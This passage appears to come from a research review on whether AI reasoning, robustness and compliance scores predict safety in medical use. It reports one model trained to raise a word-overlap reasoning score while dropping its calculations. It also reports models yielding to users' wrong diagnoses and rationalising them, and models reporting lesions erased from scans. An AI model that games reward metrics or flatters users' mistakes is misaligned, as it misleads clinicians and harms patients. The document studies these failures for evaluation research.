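The additive reward raised accuracy but lowered F1, as the model wrote fewer of the reference steps. The new reward raised F1 substantially, but without the curriculum, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with the additive reward. Combining the new reward with the curriculum gave the best result. The researchers did not try the additive reward with the same curriculum, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from the reward formula.

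Training with the additive reward was also unstable and broke down by step 1,500. The paper presents this as a weakness of additive rewards, but training with the answer-only reward, which has no reasoning score to add, broke down at the same point.

In a separate test of different weights, raising the weight on reasoning from 0.35 to 0.65 increased F1 only from 0.728 to 0.736, while accuracy fell from 82.7% to 78.5%. These figures come from a validation set drawn from the training data, so they are not comparable with those in the table. They suggest that the main effect of a larger weight on this F1 is to lower accuracy.

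A higher F1 after training does not necessarily mean better reasoning. Training raised InternVL3.5-4B's F1 from 0.432 to 0.833, above all 20 models in the main comparison, and its average number of steps from 3.75 to 9.49, but its accuracy afterward was only 45.8%. In one geometry problem, the original Qwen model calculated each length and got the correct area, 200. After training, it named the right operations but left out the calculations and answered 100. The paper acknowledges that word overlap cannot show whether the numbers in a step are correct.

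### Rewarding the weakest quality

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization*, try to stop good scores from making up for bad ones. In their June 2026 method, a model grades each reasoning step on several qualities, such as visual grounding and logical consistency. A search then looks for traces whose weakest quality is as strong as possible. For scores vⱼ between 0 and 1 and ideal scores zⱼ, it maximises:

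g = −max(zⱼ − vⱼ) − 0.1 × Σ(zⱼ − vⱼ)

The first term is the largest shortfall from the ideal. The second is a small penalty for all the shortfalls combined. It separates traces whose largest shortfalls are equal and makes the result less dependent on one mistaken grade.

Suppose the ideal is 1 on every quality. One trace scores 0.3 for visual grounding and 1 for both logic and clarity, and another scores 0.7 on all three. The first has the higher average, 0.77 against 0.70, but its g is −0.77, compared with −0.39 for the second, so the search ranks the second higher. This suits multimodal reasoning, because perfect logic does not make up for misreading the image.

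On M3CoT, a test of multimodal reasoning, the full method scored 79.7%, and a search using a weighted sum scored 75.3%. Lv and colleagues take this as evidence for concentrating on the weakest quality. However, the full method also includes training on the traces it finds, and without that training the weakest-quality search scored 73.6%. The paper does not specify whether the weighted-sum version included this training. If it did, the weakest-quality rule was 4.4 points better. If it did not, the fair comparison is with 73.6%, and the weighted sum was 1.7 points better.

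The method also brings back a weighted sum when it chooses which traces to train on:

Final score = 0.5 × g + 0.5 × C

As before, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the trace with poor visual grounding has a correct answer and the balanced trace has a wrong one, their final scores are 0.12 and −0.20, so the method ranks the poorly grounded trace higher. With three qualities and an ideal of 1 for each, g runs from −1.3 to 0, and a trace with a wrong answer can outscore one with a correct answer only if its g is higher by more than 1. A correct answer can therefore outweigh almost any weakness in the reasoning, including the misread image that the method was meant to penalise.

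## Do the scores predict which models can be trusted in high-stakes use?

A score can be reliable and distinct from accuracy but still not help a hospital decide whether to use a model. It also needs predictive validity, which is how well it forecasts a later outcome that matters, such as the errors a model makes in use.

A trustworthy model would make few harmful errors on new cases. Its answers would stay the same after medically irrelevant changes, such as reordering the options, and it would decline to answer when the evidence is missing. People would also make better decisions with it than without it.

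Accuracy scores can miss unsafe omissions, inconsistent answers and a failure to improve users' decisions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of patients' questions about lung conditions, scored accuracy and safety separately because some answers described the disease correctly but left out an essential warning sign. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) argue that correct answers mean little if they change with minor changes to the input. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which GPT-4 did well on its own, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

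### What a score has to add

Evaluators already have accuracy, so a reasoning or compliance score is worth its cost only if it improves a forecast based on accuracy. Suppose that, across many models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.7 with safety in use, and the reasoning score has a correlation of 0.6. If r is the correlation between the two scores, the share of the variation in safety that they explain together is:

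R² = (0.7² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 × r) / (1 − r²)

Accuracy alone explains 49% of the variance in safety. If the correlation between accuracy and the reasoning score is 0.3, adding the reasoning score raises this to 66%. If the correlation is 0.8, the figure stays at 49%, because the reasoning score mostly duplicates the information in accuracy. A reasoning score can therefore correlate well with safety and still add almost nothing to a prediction based on accuracy.

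The test applies both to choosing a model and to deciding whether to trust a particular answer. A score could help with judging an answer but not with choosing a model, since two models with the same average score may differ in how well their reasoning traces reveal their mistakes.

### Removing images and changing the options

Gu, Fu and colleagues stress-tested six models in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a September 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*.

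The table shows the preprint's results for five of the models on multiple-choice cases from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. The last two columns cover 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would get 20% of these right.

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without | Image needed, with | Image needed, without |
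|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored within two points of each other on JAMA, but without the images their scores fell by 4, 10 and 2 points respectively. GPT-4o ranked last of the five models on accuracy but was the most cautious. It scored 3.4% on the last test because it often refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want from a model that has not received the scan.

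Gu and colleagues then replaced all four wrong options on each of the 175 questions with options from unrelated questions. GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20.0%, no better than guessing, so its earlier successes depended on the particular set of options. With images, the same change made the questions easier, and GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9%. Reordering the options had smaller effects. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points without images (ten questions) and gained 4.6 points with them (eight questions), and both differences could be chance.

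Another test replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which the preprint attributes to brittle associations between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored at most 17%, so GPT-5 evidently used the new image in many cases. The preprint also acknowledges that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

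There is less evidence about reasoning. On about 100 questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. Gu and colleagues also read the models' explanations and found invented visual findings alongside correct answers, and early misreadings that later steps reinforced. They give examples but don't report how often these errors occurred, so the audit can't establish whether models with better reasoning did better on the other tests.

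The stress tests don't measure errors in hospitals either. They are probably closer to clinical use than ordinary accuracy tests are, because real images can be missing or poor. But robustness scores, like reasoning scores, need evidence that they predict how models perform in practice.

### Erasing the finding from newer models' images

All six models are now old. The closest test of current models, in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026), covered nine commercial models in November 2026. It is a different test, so it cannot show how much models have improved since GPT-5.

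The researchers took 219 images with a marked lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour, and used image-editing software to fill in the lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, they made the same edit elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. They also used 288 unedited images without a lesion. For each image, the model answered a question such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" It could also refer the case to someone else or ask for a better image.

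| Model | Correct when the lesion is present | Finding reported after erasure | Finding reported on unedited lesion-free images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% |
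| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% |

When the researchers showed them a plain grey image, all nine models asked for a better one instead of guessing as GPT-5 had. Not every recent model is this cautious. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), without the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present, but Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 86% of its correct answers, mostly by answering "no".

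Some of the reports after erasure were reasonable, because the editing often left visible signs of the finding. Two specialists accepted only 20 of 36 erasures as free of it. On those 20 images, the nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time.

Gurram and colleagues emphasise that models with similar accuracy on images with lesions differed by about 20 points in how often they reported a lesion that had been erased. Accuracy on ordinary lesion-free images predicts this rate much better. Across the nine models, the rate of false findings on those images has a correlation of 0.90 with the rate after erasure, compared with 0.25 for accuracy on images with lesions. Nine models is a small sample, but a hospital could apparently have predicted much of the result from ordinary accuracy if it had also tested the models on healthy patients.

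The study also contains a warning about relying on stress tests. The researchers trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images like those in the test. They measured its sensitivity to the lesion as:

Sensitivity gap = share of erased images where the model denies the finding − share of control images where it denies the finding

A referral counts as a denial. The gap is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. MedScope-4B scored 0.758 on edited images, far above the best commercial model's 0.470, but its high score did not predict an improvement on real ones. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, with one frame in each pair showing a polyp, it scored 0.243 on a similar measure, no better than the model it was built on.

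### Using the reasoning score as a filter

A reasoning score might show which answers need checking, even if it doesn't help a hospital choose a model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases with 80% accuracy, and a grader flags faulty reasoning in 15% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. These are close to the rates of false content in MM-THEBench.

The grader flags 120 of the 800 correct answers and 60 of the 200 wrong ones. That leaves 820 unflagged cases, of which 680 are correct, so accuracy among them is 83%. The other 140 errors pass. In general, if the grader flags a share c of correct answers and a share w of wrong ones:

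odds that an unflagged answer is correct = original odds × (1 − c) / (1 − w)

Here the odds of a correct answer rise from 4 overall to 4 × 0.85/0.70, or about 4.9, among the unflagged cases. To reach 95% accuracy in those cases without flagging more correct answers, the grader would have to flag about 82% of the wrong ones.

The flags are still somewhat useful for deciding what to check first. A doctor who reviews the 180 flagged cases will find 60 errors, compared with 36 in 180 cases picked at random.

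A better grader could do much more, but it would have to outperform a grader given only the answer. The last two rows of the table apply Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates from Tu and colleagues' study to the same 1,000 cases, first without the reasoning trace and then with it.

| Filter | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Accuracy of passed answers | Answers sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
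| None | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0 |
| Flags for faulty reasoning | 680 | 140 | 83% | 180 |
| Claude judges the answer without the trace | 728 | 58 | 93% | 214 |
| Claude judges the answer with the trace | 448 | 16 | 97% | 536 |

Reading the trace catches 42 more errors but also sends 280 more correct answers for review. The extra review may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for routine paperwork. The rates come from factual questions without images, so they illustrate the trade-off but can't be used to predict how Claude would do on scans.

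### Are more accurate models more dangerous when wrong?

Hospitals might instead use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, December 2026) reports that larger models and more computing power raise average accuracy but also the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. The study behind this report does not support such a strong claim.

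Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. The questions were text-only, so the study does not test how well models read scans. A radiologist labelled each wrong option according to whether acting on it could cause meaningful harm. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and measured a model's confidence by how consistently it chose the same option. They counted an error as dangerously overconfident if the model chose a potentially harmful option with at least 80% confidence.

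The models answered under six conditions. These included no added material, articles from a radiology website, a report that an AI system had compiled by searching that website in several steps, and an explanation written by a clinician who knew the correct answer.

| Material given to the models | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
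| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Retrieved articles | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation and a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The average rate of dangerously overconfident errors was 8.0% with no added material, and none of the added materials raised it. Across the six conditions, accuracy correlated at −0.99 with the rate of high-risk errors, so it predicts them very well here, although much of that correlation comes from the two conditions that practically give the answer away. The main exception is the multi-step search, with which the models gave more correct answers than with the retrieved articles but also made dangerous errors more often. The models differed in training and design as well as size, and Wind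 and colleagues say explicitly that their study cannot isolate the effect of size.

Their results on confidence are more worrying. Without added material, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. Confidence in wrong answers rose by 0.4 points for each extra point of accuracy, so the more accurate models' confidence gave users less warning of mistakes. A model that chooses the same option every time is stable, so stability alone is weak evidence that an answer is safe.

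### When the user supplies the mistake

When a patient or doctor suggests a wrong diagnosis, a trustworthy model should resist it, but a model's accuracy may not predict whether it will. *Benchmarking and Mitigate Psychological Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested multimodal models under several kinds of social pressure and found that giving in was only weakly related to a model's accuracy or size. Reasoning may not help either. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a study in which larger models resisted better, but reasoning models sometimes constructed a justification for the user's false belief.

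MISP-Bench separates the effect of a wrong answer from that of a bad rationale. The benchmark contains 1,430 medical multiple-choice questions and 294 mathematics problems, according to Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026), a summary of a preprint by Jeong, Kim and colleagues. The main test covered ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In seven of them, a wrong answer and a bad rationale together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

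The summary's conclusion that developers need to protect against either wrong answers or bad rationales, but not both, does not follow. Suppose a wrong answer alone lowers accuracy by 20 points, a bad rationale alone by 15, and both together by 25. Because these effects overlap, neutralising the rationale when both are present recovers only 5 points, rather than 15, and leaves a loss of 20.

When the researchers also told the models to verify the reasoning before answering, some models recovered, but four of the ten did worse. According to the summary, the weaker models' limited reasoning ability gave them more opportunity to rationalise the user's mistake. MISP-Bench does not test whether a high score for reasoning quality predicts resistance to such mistakes, and the summary mentions no images.

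### What radiologists do with shown reasoning

Reasoning can also make a model safer by helping users catch errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group had no AI help, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

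Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points above the group without help and 7.2 points above the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists followed the model do not fit that explanation well.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
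|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a single diagnosis. They followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong than when it was right. So the reasoning seems to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, but no better at catching wrong ones. GPT-4 was also correct more often with step-by-step reasoning (80% of cases) than with a single diagnosis (75%), which explains part of the benefit. When the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

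Radiologists did not over-rely on GPT-4 more when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a single diagnosis. They did when it listed five diagnoses, perhaps because the list made them less likely to think of other possibilities. However, GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, and a newer model might make more persuasive mistakes.

The experiment also suggests that ratings of helpfulness can hide differences in accuracy. Radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, although accuracy differed by almost ten points between the best and worst formats.

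Driving would need separate tests. A radiologist can read a trace before acting on it, but a passenger has no time to check why a car's model decided not to brake. Investigators could still use a trace after a crash, and software could use one to block an unsafe manoeuvre if it detected the fault quickly enough. The relevant outcomes in driving are collisions, near misses and interventions by safety drivers, so the radiology results are weak evidence about whether a reasoning score would predict safety on the road.

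### Does compliance predict safety?

The case for using compliance, the rate of usable replies, as a predictor is even weaker. In Gurram and colleagues' test, the scoring program could read at least 99.6% of every commercial model's answers, yet the same models reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions. Compliance could not have predicted that difference because the models barely differed on it.

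Harder compliance tests do distinguish between models, but a model with a higher score may not be safer. For the X-ray of the healthy wrist, the reply that invented a fracture was the more compliant one. In MISP-Bench, four models may have gone further wrong because they obeyed the instruction to verify the reasoning. Gurram and colleagues also gave three models a prompt that urged caution, but the models still reported more than a third of the erased lesions.

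Compliance should matter more when the instruction is a safety measure, such as "refer the patient if the scan is unreadable" or "always list the warning signs". Evaluators should therefore report compliance with safety instructions separately from compliance with word limits and formats.

Some medical studies now collect the data needed to answer this question. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, reports instruction compliance for six language models alongside harmfulness, invented content and omissions. But six models are too few to tell whether compliance scores improve on predictions made from accuracy alone.

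### A study that would settle the matter

A convincing study would start by scoring several dozen models on accuracy, soundness, visual grounding and compliance, and fixing those scores in advance. The models would then answer new cases from hospitals that had contributed nothing to their training or to the tests. Specialists who did not know the scores would record which errors could harm a patient. For each case, the researchers would estimate:

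log-odds of a harmful error = b₀ + b₁ × accuracy + b₂ × reasoning + b₃ × compliance

Accuracy in this formula means the model's past accuracy on similar cases, because nobody knows in advance whether the new answer is right. The reasoning and compliance scores are for the new response. The researchers would fit the formula on some hospitals, then check whether it predicts errors at the others better than a formula that uses accuracy alone. They would need many cases, because a model that makes harmful errors in 2% of cases would make about 100 such errors in 5,000 cases.

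A second part would randomly assign doctors to see no AI output, the AI's diagnosis alone, or the AI's diagnosis and reasoning. The two groups shown AI output would see the same diagnoses, some of them wrong. This would avoid the main problem with Spitzer and colleagues' comparison.

Another group of doctors could see deliberately faulty reasoning. If doctors make equally good decisions with sound and faulty reasoning, the soundness of the trace is not what helps them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a similar test of an AI system that is not a language model. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons given for a recommended insulin dose without telling the clinicians.

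None of the studies described so far combines these parts. *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding* (Wang, Lin and Yang, September 2026) reviewed 37 studies of general-purpose models in eye care and found little testing on new patients over time, and little evidence on how well models detect their own failures or how clinicians use the models. The review also suggests that a forecast has to be specific to the task. Models copied measurements from standard reports fairly reliably, but in one study ChatGPT chose an appropriate artificial lens for cataract surgery in only 37.8% of eyes, compared with 72.1% for surgeons.
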